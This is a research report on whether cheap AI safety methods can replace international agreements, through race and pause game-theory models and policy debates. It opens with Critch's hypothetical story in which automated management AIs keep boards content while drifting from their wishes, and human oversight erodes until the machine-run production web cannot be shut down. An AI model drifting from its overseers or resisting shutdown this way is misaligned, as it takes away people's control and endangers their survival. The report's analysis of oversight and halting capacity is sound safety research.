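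Critch illustrated the concern with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, technology companies start selling "management assistants" that study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. The software can do almost all of a manager's job. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

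The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. One firm develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these firms.

At first people benefit, because goods become very cheap. The low prices also make it hard to prove in court that the firms are doing harm, and regulators learn little from audits once the firms stop using ordinary currencies. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the factories too much to shut them down. The factories then use up farmland, drinking water and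 oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch then varies the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of falling behind, and the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues even if someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on which participant takes which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking, and it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade one member to eat elsewhere.

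In the version with automated banks, countries also compete. Some governments loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter governments must then loosen their own rules or lose influence. A treaty would help because no government in the story can slow the process alone without falling behind.

Critch proposes two kinds of remedy, both of which he considers valuable and "arguably necessary". One is to give every participant strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure and create more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

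### Whether the story depends on misalignment

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that these failures were ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants were not pursuing their users' goals. Christiano made the same objection, asking why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

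Critch replied by describing how the boards lose control. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly and the board corrects it. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive more and more often to act without meeting first. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they have no agreement to stop together. Critch suggested that antitrust law might be one obstacle to such an agreement.

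Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. A system with a one in ten thousand chance of error at each decision will almost certainly make one within a million decisions. The board in his story accepts a small loss of alignment at each step, and these add up to a large loss.

Christiano answered that it is a central example of misalignment when an executive keeps its board content from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants. Every bad outcome in the story requires companies to compromise on alignment. If alignment were cheaper, they would compromise less, more of the systems in use would be aligned, and misaligned systems would have a smaller competitive advantage.

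Critch conceded that lowering the alignment tax would make the trade-off less tempting. He still thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could bargain, because technology companies already had reasons to make their systems do what the companies wanted. This disagreement is about research priorities and does not refute Christiano's point about the alignment tax.

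They also disagreed about how quickly ruthless competitors would win. Christiano imagined somebody who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share would fall by only about 31%, which strengthens his argument that people could spend a good deal on human needs without losing much of their share.

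Critch agreed that supporting humans would be only a small disadvantage in the long run, but he expected a larger one early on. He described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One of them develops a more ruthless business subculture, too gradually for the leaders to meet and regulate it. That culture pulls ahead, and the other allows a similar subculture in order to keep up. To explain why the ruthless groups would do well, he cited Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. Christiano didn't see why competing firms would cooperate this way, since a firm that shared its discoveries freely would lose to one that sold them.

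The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the story would not be very plausible if either alignment or coordination were much better, and Critch agreed. Cheap alignment is therefore a substitute for an agreement in preventing this catastrophe, but it has to be cheap to run as well as to train. The board meetings count toward the alignment tax, and a method that required them might be too slow for a fast market even if training cost nothing. Dai had raised a similar difficulty, that aligned systems might have to wait for humans to think.

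### Aligned AI in the hands of states

Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, thought governments could prevent the catastrophe if their AI advisers were reasonably well aligned. The advisers would warn leaders that unregulated AI was going to kill everyone, including them. A few powers could then force a slowdown. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world's more than $130 trillion in output, and China produced over $14 trillion. Shulman considered these powers few enough to bargain with each other, and rich enough to accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He warned that this could change if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match them.

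Shulman was defending alignment research, but his argument supports the complement claim better than the substitution claim, because in his account aligned AI helps governments see that they need to act together. Critch was less confident and put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at at least 10%.

War could also break out without any AI system betraying its owner. Another participant imagined military leaders who overestimate how well their AI systems can handle a crisis. The systems honestly recommend automatic threats of retaliation, the threats trigger one another, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast this danger. His reply is reassuring only if leaders test their systems' judgment before relying on it, and rivalry gives them a reason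 to hurry.

Later writers have asked whether coalitions that invest in safety and human wellbeing might lose out to coalitions that don't. One reply is that people with aligned AI could ask it which forms of government would leave them powerless, and avoid them. This works better if the AI answers to people rather than institutions, because an AI that faithfully pursued a company's official mission might still harm the company's employees and customers.

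Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives numbers that help show how rivalry would look with and without cheap safety. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose your country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40 and a shared order at 70. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 (a 50% chance of survival times 100) and holding back is worth 63 (90% times 70), so your country holds back too. If the rival is going to rush, getting there first is worth 50 and letting the rival win is worth 16 (40% times 40), so your country rushes. This is a trust game because your country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

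Now suppose that cheap and effective safety methods reduce the risk of extinction to 2% in every case. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 98 to your country and holding back about 69, so it rushes. If both rush and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect about 69, the same as if both had held back. If the race also brings even a slight risk of war, both would be better off without it. Cheap safety makes the world far safer from AI, but it also turns the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma about who will lead. This result depends on the values chosen for the three worlds. It applies to states that care a great deal about leadership, which would find a pause agreement harder to keep.

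### Preparing for expensive safety

Nobody can be sure that safety will be cheap. Carlsmith therefore argues for "building the brakes", or giving humanity the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that this is necessary. He reasons that alignment research takes time, and that if humanity can't slow development, it has no plan if researchers need more time.

Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling advanced chips, which come from few suppliers. Better algorithms would gradually weaken these controls, and he cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with 1% in about four and a half.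 Progress would probably slow during a pause, but AI that automates research could speed it up.

Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt AI development on demand. Governments would need to know where advanced chips are, monitor how owners use them, enforce restrictions and plan for emergencies. They want this infrastructure in place before a halt begins. They think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to.

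They expect the switch to be used. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, and they think a halt might have to last for decades. They also recommend the switch to sceptics, who can treat it as insurance, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and international instability.

This example uses invented numbers to show when the capacity to halt AI is worth building as insurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that safety proves too expensive for states to adopt unprompted, and that a successful halt would then save 1,000 after subtracting the benefits of AI lost during the halt. The capacity costs 10 to build, and states that have it ready have a 30% chance of using it successfully. There is also a 5% chance that somebody abuses it or halts AI needlessly, causing a loss of 100, which adds an expected loss of 5.

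Building the capacity now has a net expected value of 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 − 10 − 5 = 15, so states should build it even though there is a 97% chance that it will never prevent a catastrophe.

They could instead wait and build it only if safety proves expensive. They would then bear the cost and the risk of abuse, 15 in all, only one time in ten, for an expected 1.5. But starting late could reduce their chance of success. If the chance falls from 30% to 5%, waiting is worth 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 − 1.5 = 3.5, and they should build now. If it falls only to 25%, waiting is worth 23.5, and they should wait. The insurance argument therefore requires both uncertainty about the tax and a late start that is much less likely to work.

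Evidence that safety is cheap weakens the case for insurance. If researchers reduced the chance that safety is expensive from 10% to 4%, the expected benefit of building now would fall from 30 to 12, below its cost of 15. However, the chance that safety is expensive has to include the possibility that a cheap method seems to work and later fails.

### What an agreement might cost

The example is just as sensitive to the chance of abuse or a needless halt. If that chance is 20% instead of 5%, the expected gain from building the capacity disappears. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously, and his main worry about restraint is concentrated power.

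Somebody has to decide whether the next AI system is safe enough to build. Within a country, a regulator can approve a company's plans without developing AI itself, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries would find it much harder to agree on inspectors they both trust. If the United States had to explain its most advanced methods to an international body, it would expect China to learn them, and a leak could help secret projects catch up. States could avoid this by merging their AI programmes, or one dominant power could impose the rules on everyone else, but either would concentrate a great deal of power. Even if safety measures cost little, an agreement on safety standards faces the same problems of trust and leaks if its inspectors need to see how a system works.

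Secret research on algorithms is harder to detect than a data centre, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule it out frightening in itself. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries. But he notes that unrestrained AI development may concentrate power too, and that slower development would give societies more time to protect their checks and balances.

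Delay also postpones the benefits of safe AI, which might include cures for disease and protection against other catastrophes. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year and humanity's risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at 0.1% a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, a delay would be worthwhile if each year of it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite achievable for several years, though perhaps not for decades. If cheap methods had already brought the risk down to half a percentage point, even a long pause could reduce it by no more than that.

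Aligned AI might reduce some of the obstacles to agreements. Carlsmith expects AI to help with monitoring chips and perhaps with judging safety without exposing secrets, but he considers restraint an especially political problem, which may be harder to hand over to machines. Kosoy suggested that AI systems aligned with their users could design more cooperative successors, and would have a reason to do so if they thought other systems might do the same. Critch and Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. States would need to trust such systems before using them to negotiate, and by then the most dangerous part of the race might already be over.

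### How much of the substitution claim survives

Both arguments are consistent with the claim that cheap safety makes a safety-standard agreement less necessary for preventing loss of control, but they narrow the conditions under which it holds. The low alignment tax has to include the cost of human oversight, and governments have to learn about it early enough to rely on it. A low tax is not a reason to forgo agreements on war, misuse or the concentration of power, although the benefits of those agreements still have to outweigh their costs.

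A government that became confident that alignment is cheap could drop its demand for a treaty on alignment standards and still want international monitoring of advanced chips. Monitoring would help it detect a rival's attempt at military dominance and keep a halt to AI development possible if the government turned out to be wrong about alignment.

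## Race models: does cheaper safety make competitors safer without an agreement?

The substitution claim holds only if rivals adopt cheap safety methods voluntarily. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied whether they would, using models of races without a treaty. In the two-state game at the start, each state was either safe or unsafe. In most race models, developers choose how safe to be, so they can use a better safety method either to reduce risk or to go faster at the same risk.

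### How much speed a team gains by cutting safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

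A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The parameter μ is the widest possible gap in capability between teams. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which makes up for the whole gap if μ is 1 but only a tenth of it if μ is 10. A low alignment tax therefore corresponds to a high μ, because cutting safety gains a team little relative to differences in capability.

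Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level, up to the maximum of 1.

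If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams take fewer risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again up to 1. These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
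| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak team wins, and weak teams are the ones that take large risks. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on μ and enmity.

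The risk falls as μ rises in all three columns, so in this model cheaper safety does make competitors safer without an agreement, though not always safe. For two bitter enemies with μ at 10, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows either team's capability, 1.3% if each knows only its own, and almost 10% if each knows both. Two teams that know they are nearly level will still cut safety, because a small gain in speed is enough to win.

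Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about μ, since the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward. Such approaches are close to what Christiano means by competitive alignment.

### Spending a safety breakthrough on performance

Raising μ makes recklessness less useful, but a real safety breakthrough might have a different effect. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe explored this possibility in a 2022 working paper on the trade-off between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces the model with a puzzle. In it, researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every relevant company and government, yet several years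 later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

Cheaper safety may lead competitors to take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. Cyclists who wear helmets may ride a little faster, but they are usually still safer overall. AI developers may lose more of the safety benefit because they also have to outcompete their rivals.

In the model, a developer chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a developer can get the same performance more safely, or higher performance at the same risk. Competitors may move along the new curve toward higher performance until they are no safer than before.

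An invented example shows how the gain can disappear. Two equal firms each choose a performance level up to 100, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. Every unit of performance adds a fixed amount to the risk that the winner's system causes a disaster. Only the winner gets a payoff, and only if there is no disaster.

| Risk added by each unit of performance | Performance each firm chooses | Chance of disaster |
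|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67 | 33% |
| 0.33% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.17% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% |

At first, halving the risk per unit of performance doesn't reduce the danger. Both firms double their performance, their odds against each other stay the same, and each still accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster. Once they reach the performance limit, taking more risk no longer helps them compete, so each further improvement in safety reduces the danger. Modeling Cooperation reports the same pattern, in which small safety insights may have no effect until the cost of alignment falls far enough for companies to reach a performance boundary, where higher performance is prohibitively expensive.

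The safety gain cancels out exactly in the first three rows because, in this example, a firm's chance of winning is its share of performance. Under other rules, some of the gain would remain. The example shows that competitors can all adopt a safety method and still be in as much danger as before.

An agreement could prevent this. If the two firms promised to stay at a performance of 33 while the risk per unit fell from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of disaster would fall to 17% and neither firm's system would perform worse than before the breakthrough. Each firm would still gain a little by secretly exceeding the limit, so the agreement would need verification.

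Modeling Cooperation describes several cases in which safety research does reduce risk without an agreement:

- Developers may already be at the performance boundary. They are likely to be there if they care little about safety, so safety research can help most where developers are most reckless.
- An insight may not scale with performance. If, in the example, a method halved the risk of systems up to a performance of 33 but did nothing for stronger ones, both firms would stay at 33 and the chance of disaster would fall to 17%.
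- Researchers may help only the leader. If the breakthrough reached just one of the two firms, that firm would run a 28% risk and its rival 38%, and the overall risk would dip from 33% to 32%.
- If the leader is at the boundary, help for the laggard can also reduce risk.

However, a safety method that also helps researchers build more capable systems could push the boundary outwards, which would lead to some risk compensation.

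In this model, total risk can even rise after a safety breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice, because it requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for choosing the winner. It is more plausible that only part of the safety benefit would be lost.

### How much a small lead is worth

The gain from cutting safety also depends on how likely a small lead is to win the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls this the decisiveness of a race. Its model keeps Armstrong and colleagues' score but adds luck, so a state whose score is L higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)), where m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2, and an 88% chance when m is 20. As m approaches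 infinity, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the higher score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states don't know each other's capabilities, risk rises with decisiveness (m) wherever there is any risk. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher in extremely decisive races than in races decided almost entirely by luck.

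Their model has no separate alignment tax, but one is easy to add. Let t be the performance that a state gives up by moving from no precautions to complete safety; t is 1 in the original model. Take two states that know they are equally capable. If one cuts safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mtε/4, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The extra risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, since it wins half the time. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = 2/(mte), again capped at 1.

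Both states therefore choose complete safety without an agreement if m × t × e is at most 2. If enmity is 0.9, the tax can be at most 0.22 when decisiveness is 10 and 0.022 when it is 100. So a tax that has little effect in a slow, uncertain competition may be ten times too high for complete safety in a decisive one.

The formula also helps explain why a safety breakthrough reduces risk in some models and not in others. With m = 2.5, t = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 20%. If researchers bring the safe system closer to the best reckless one, so that t falls to 0.5, both states choose complete safety. If they instead make every system half as risky at its existing performance, and nothing else limits performance, a reckless state can push performance twice as far. Then t doubles to 2 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

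A discovery lowers the alignment tax only if it brings the performance of safe systems closer to that of the best reckless ones. The claim that cheap safety can replace international agreements depends on that kind of progress, or on a performance limit that stops reckless developers from pulling further ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible. The United States spent heavily and tested the first one in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had earlier feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

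The example fits the theory but doesn't isolate decisiveness. The United States had also entered the war by 1942, so enmity had risen too.

Adding luck also changes the advice about secrecy. In one simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. Weak states have less reason to gamble when they can see that they are far behind, while near-equals have more reason to gamble when they can see how close they are.

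### When danger had been keeping states patient

In the models so far, every developer must enter the race now. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states wait until they understand a technology better. Two states move through three levels of knowledge, with a fixed chance of advancing in each period. At each step, a state can either wait or deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. A state at the second level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, and a state at the third level can deploy without any danger. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1.

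Making the most capable version safer has two effects. It reduces the chance of disaster each time a state deploys that version, and it makes states more willing to deploy it. In an example with enmity at 0.3, one state starts ahead:

| Chance that the most capable version causes a disaster | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both hold off at first, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up |
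| About 17% to 20% | The laggard holds off, and both use the most capable version if it catches up |
| Below about 17% | Both always use the most capable version |

The overall risk jumps each time the states become bolder. A safety improvement that cuts the danger from 21% to 16% therefore leaves the world less safe, but once the danger is below 17%, further improvements always help. Stafford and colleagues report the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so the jumps do not come from states failing to coordinate on a safer equilibrium.

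Greater enmity between competitors never makes a race safer, but it does make safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals are already willing to deploy the most capable version even when it is very risky, so a safety improvement is less likely to lead them to deploy something they would otherwise have avoided.

This result is less reassuring than Modeling Cooperation's remark that a rise in total risk is highly unlikely, though Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also worked on the model behind that remark. The two differ partly because Stafford and colleagues give states only a few options, so a slight improvement can lead a state to deploy instead of wait. With many versions to choose from, states would probably respond more gradually.

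The draft gives fully autonomous weapons as a possible case. According to the draft, major military powers have refrained from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. Partial advances in safety could lead governments to believe such weapons are safe enough to field while substantial risks remain.

In the worked game at the start, this kind of improvement reduces the harm h more than the tax t. If fear of an accident has kept states from rushing, safer technology may mean they need an agreement that they previously did without.

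### What developers do with cheaper computing power

Developers also have to divide their resources between safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects that division. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between the two. Its performance, p, is proportional to the amount it devotes to performance raised to the power β. Its safety is proportional to the amount it devotes to safety raised to the power α, times p raised to the power −θ.

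The exponent θ measures the safety tax. When θ is high, each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. When θ is zero, performance doesn't affect safety, and when θ is negative, better performance makes the system safer. Self-driving cars might have a negative θ, since few people would buy one that performed well but crashed often.

Cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer if θ is below α/β, and less safe if θ is above it. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. When a developer then doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster, which are the measure of safety here, rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 29% if θ is 2. A 19% rise would take those odds from 4 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1.

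A low safety tax can therefore change the effect of competition. If safety keeps up with performance, developers use cheaper computing power to become both more capable and safer. Otherwise, they need to increase safety spending faster than performance spending just to stay as safe as they were, and competition discourages this.

When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, it is also better to subsidise the less productive developer than its stronger rival. Close competitors keep safety high because they gain little by cutting it, while a developer that has fallen behind has more reason to cut it. When θ is high, Jensen and colleagues find that it is better to subsidise the stronger developer and relieve it of competitive pressure. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely because its rivals can no longer compete, but among states this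 would leave one country dominant.

These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, and are presented as robust observations, without proofs. Little research has measured how safety improves with computing power, so nobody can yet say with confidence which side of the threshold advanced AI is on.

### Whether safe practice spreads by imitation

In evolutionary models, developers copy whatever seems to be working for others rather than calculating an equilibrium, so a practice spreads when it earns more than the alternative. The substitution claim therefore depends on how low the cost of safety must be for safe practices to spread this way.

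In a simple version, developers meet in pairs to compete for a prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c. An unsafe developer pays nothing, but if it finishes first, then with probability r it causes a disaster and nobody gets the prize.

If safety costs money but no time, each developer has an even chance of finishing first. With a prize B, a safety cost c and a risk r from skipping safety, a safe developer earns B/2 − c on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − r)B/2, whether or not their opponents are safe. Safe practice therefore spreads whenever c is less than rB/2, and it can start with a single safe developer. If the prize is 100 and the risk is 80%, any cost below 40 is low enough.

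If safety also takes time, an unsafe developer always beats a safe one. Safe developers then get the prize only when they meet each other, so safe practice can't spread from a small beginning. It can hold its ground once it is universal, but only if c is less than B(r − ½), which is 30 in the same example. Below that limit, it spreads if enough developers are already safe:

| Cost of safety (c) | Share of developers that must already be safe |
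|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 30 or more | Safe practice cannot spread |

If the risk r is 40% instead of 80%, safe practice can't persist even when c is zero, because an unsafe developer gains more from speed than it loses from the danger. Free safety software would not be enough if using it properly delayed developers by three months. When safety takes time, an agreement could get enough developers to adopt safe practice at once for it to sustain itself, and a lower cost reduces the number of developers the agreement needs.

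Governments can also change what developers earn by taxing unsafe development or subsidising safe development. The Anh Han and colleagues (2021), whose work Jensen and colleagues summarise, found that either policy can reduce risk, but that taxes can also suppress too much innovation. Their work leaves out international competition, which may give each government a reason to regulate less than it otherwise would.

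### Why the models disagree about close races

People who think cheap safety replaces agreements may hope that cheap safety methods will spread to every serious competitor. If the methods also help trailing competitors catch up, the race becomes closer, which is good in some models and bad in others.

Armstrong and colleagues find that a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public, because the leader isn't far enough ahead to give up any of its lead for safety. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. A laggard in that position gambles on the only technology it has. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and it might still win later without gambling. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't gamble,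 so catching up makes the race more dangerous.

The models' results differ because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams make one choice that settles the race, while states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait and learn. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also respond to each other as they go, which helps explain why faster safety research makes restraint easier there.

How much safety states choose also depends on whose system can cause a disaster. In the basic versions of most of these models, only the winner's system is dangerous, so a state that expects to win gets much of the benefit of its own precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. If the two states contribute equally to the overall risk, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses only half the safety it would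 choose if the winner alone mattered, because its precautions now partly protect a world in which its enemy has won. The tax has to be lower still to make up for this.

Most of the models assume that developers know how much risk they are taking. Jensen and colleagues relax this assumption by letting one developer believe that safety is easier to achieve than it really is. That developer sees less need to invest in safety, so its mistake can make the race more dangerous. If the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster, a subsidy does more good when it goes to the developer that thinks safety is hard. When the difference is moderate, subsidising that developer can be the worse choice.

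## Models of when states would agree to hold back

In most of the race models, developers must compete and can choose only how carefully they do so. In other models, two rival states can hold back together. These models show when each state would prefer that to racing, and how that preference changes when safety becomes cheaper or racing becomes less dangerous.

### Racing or pausing

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so losing is as good as winning when W is 0 and leaves the loser with nothing when W is 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer damage of C. C has no upper limit, so a state may fear a catastrophe far more than defeat. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's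 model, by contrast, a disaster was never worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

In the model, a state that pauses never causes a catastrophe, but a state that races and wins avoids one only with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. The resulting 15% risk of catastrophe is an informed guess, which they made after looking at surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave disasters of this kind at least a 10% chance.

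Racing also makes a state faster. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If only one state races, its odds of winning rise by a factor of b = exp((1 − s)/σ). For equal rivals with σ = 0.1, b is about 4.5, so a state that races while the other pauses has an 82% chance of winning instead of 50%.

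A state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times s₁ − (1 − s₁)C, plus its chance of losing times s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C, where s₁ is the state's own safety level and s₂ is its rival's. The table applies this formula to equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. These payoffs, and the thresholds that follow, are this report's own calculations from the preprint's formulas.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races |
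|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. When C is 5, each does best by copying its rival. When C is 10, each does best by pausing, even if the other races.

In general, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival once C reaches W(1 − 1/b)L/(1 − s) − 1, where L is its chance of losing when both make the same choice. It pauses even beside a racing rival once C reaches sW(b − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1. For the equal rivals in the table, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes:

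- **Preemption:** racing is the only stable outcome. This happens between equal rivals when C is below 1.6.
- **Trust:** mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so this is a trust game. It covers values of C from 1.6 to 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause without needing any assurance, which happens when C is above 8.9.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This requires a sizeable lead. If Δ is 0.2, it happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, while the frontrunner is still the likely winner if it pauses.

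A smaller prize for the winner makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal rivals fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also helps, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the race. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing expert statements, opinion polls and AI safety summits since 2023. This evidence suggests that governments' estimate of C is rising, but it doesn't show how C compares with the value they place on winning. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

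### Safer racing can mean two different things

Suppose better safety methods raise s from 0.85 to 0.99, so that racing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The thresholds for equal rivals become 3.8 and 4.2, which leaves almost no range of C in which a pause depends on trust. Before the change, a state that put C at 3 or at 6 would have paused only if it trusted its rival. Now the state at 3 races and the state at 6 pauses, whether or not they trust their rivals.

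This result calls for caution because s sets both the residual risk from racing and the speed a state gains by racing. At s = 0.99, racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by only 1.1, which raises its chance against an equal rival from 50% to 52.5%. The speed a state gives up by choosing safety is the alignment tax in this model, so raising s lowers both the danger and the tax.

The next table changes them separately. It is also an original calculation, for equal rivals with W = 1.

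| Risk from racing | Racing multiplies the odds of winning by | Pauses beside a pausing rival when C is at least | Pauses beside a racing rival when C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 15% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 38 | 171 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

If racing remains dangerous but brings little speed, both states choose safety without an agreement, as the substitution claim predicts. If racing becomes much less dangerous but still brings a large gain in speed, a state joins a pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 38 times as bad as a safe win is good. It also needs to trust its rival, unless it considers a catastrophe more than 171 times as bad.

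When one rival has a lead of 0.2, raising s to 0.99 widens the Subversion range from 1.4–3.6 to 0.2–7.4. The frontrunner gains so little from racing that it is willing to pause. The laggard no longer fears an accident enough to do the same, so an agreement would have to give it some other reason to hold back.

States in the model also give up unusually little by pausing, because they still expect one of them to build superintelligence safely and lose nothing by waiting. The model doesn't let a state keep developing AI with stronger precautions, as it would under a safety-standard agreement. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding that option, but expect states to choose it only under very specific circumstances.

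### How much trust an agreement needs

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states should see it as a trust game, even if they only mildly prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. But a government that thinks winning is worth the risk doesn't have that preference, so it still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

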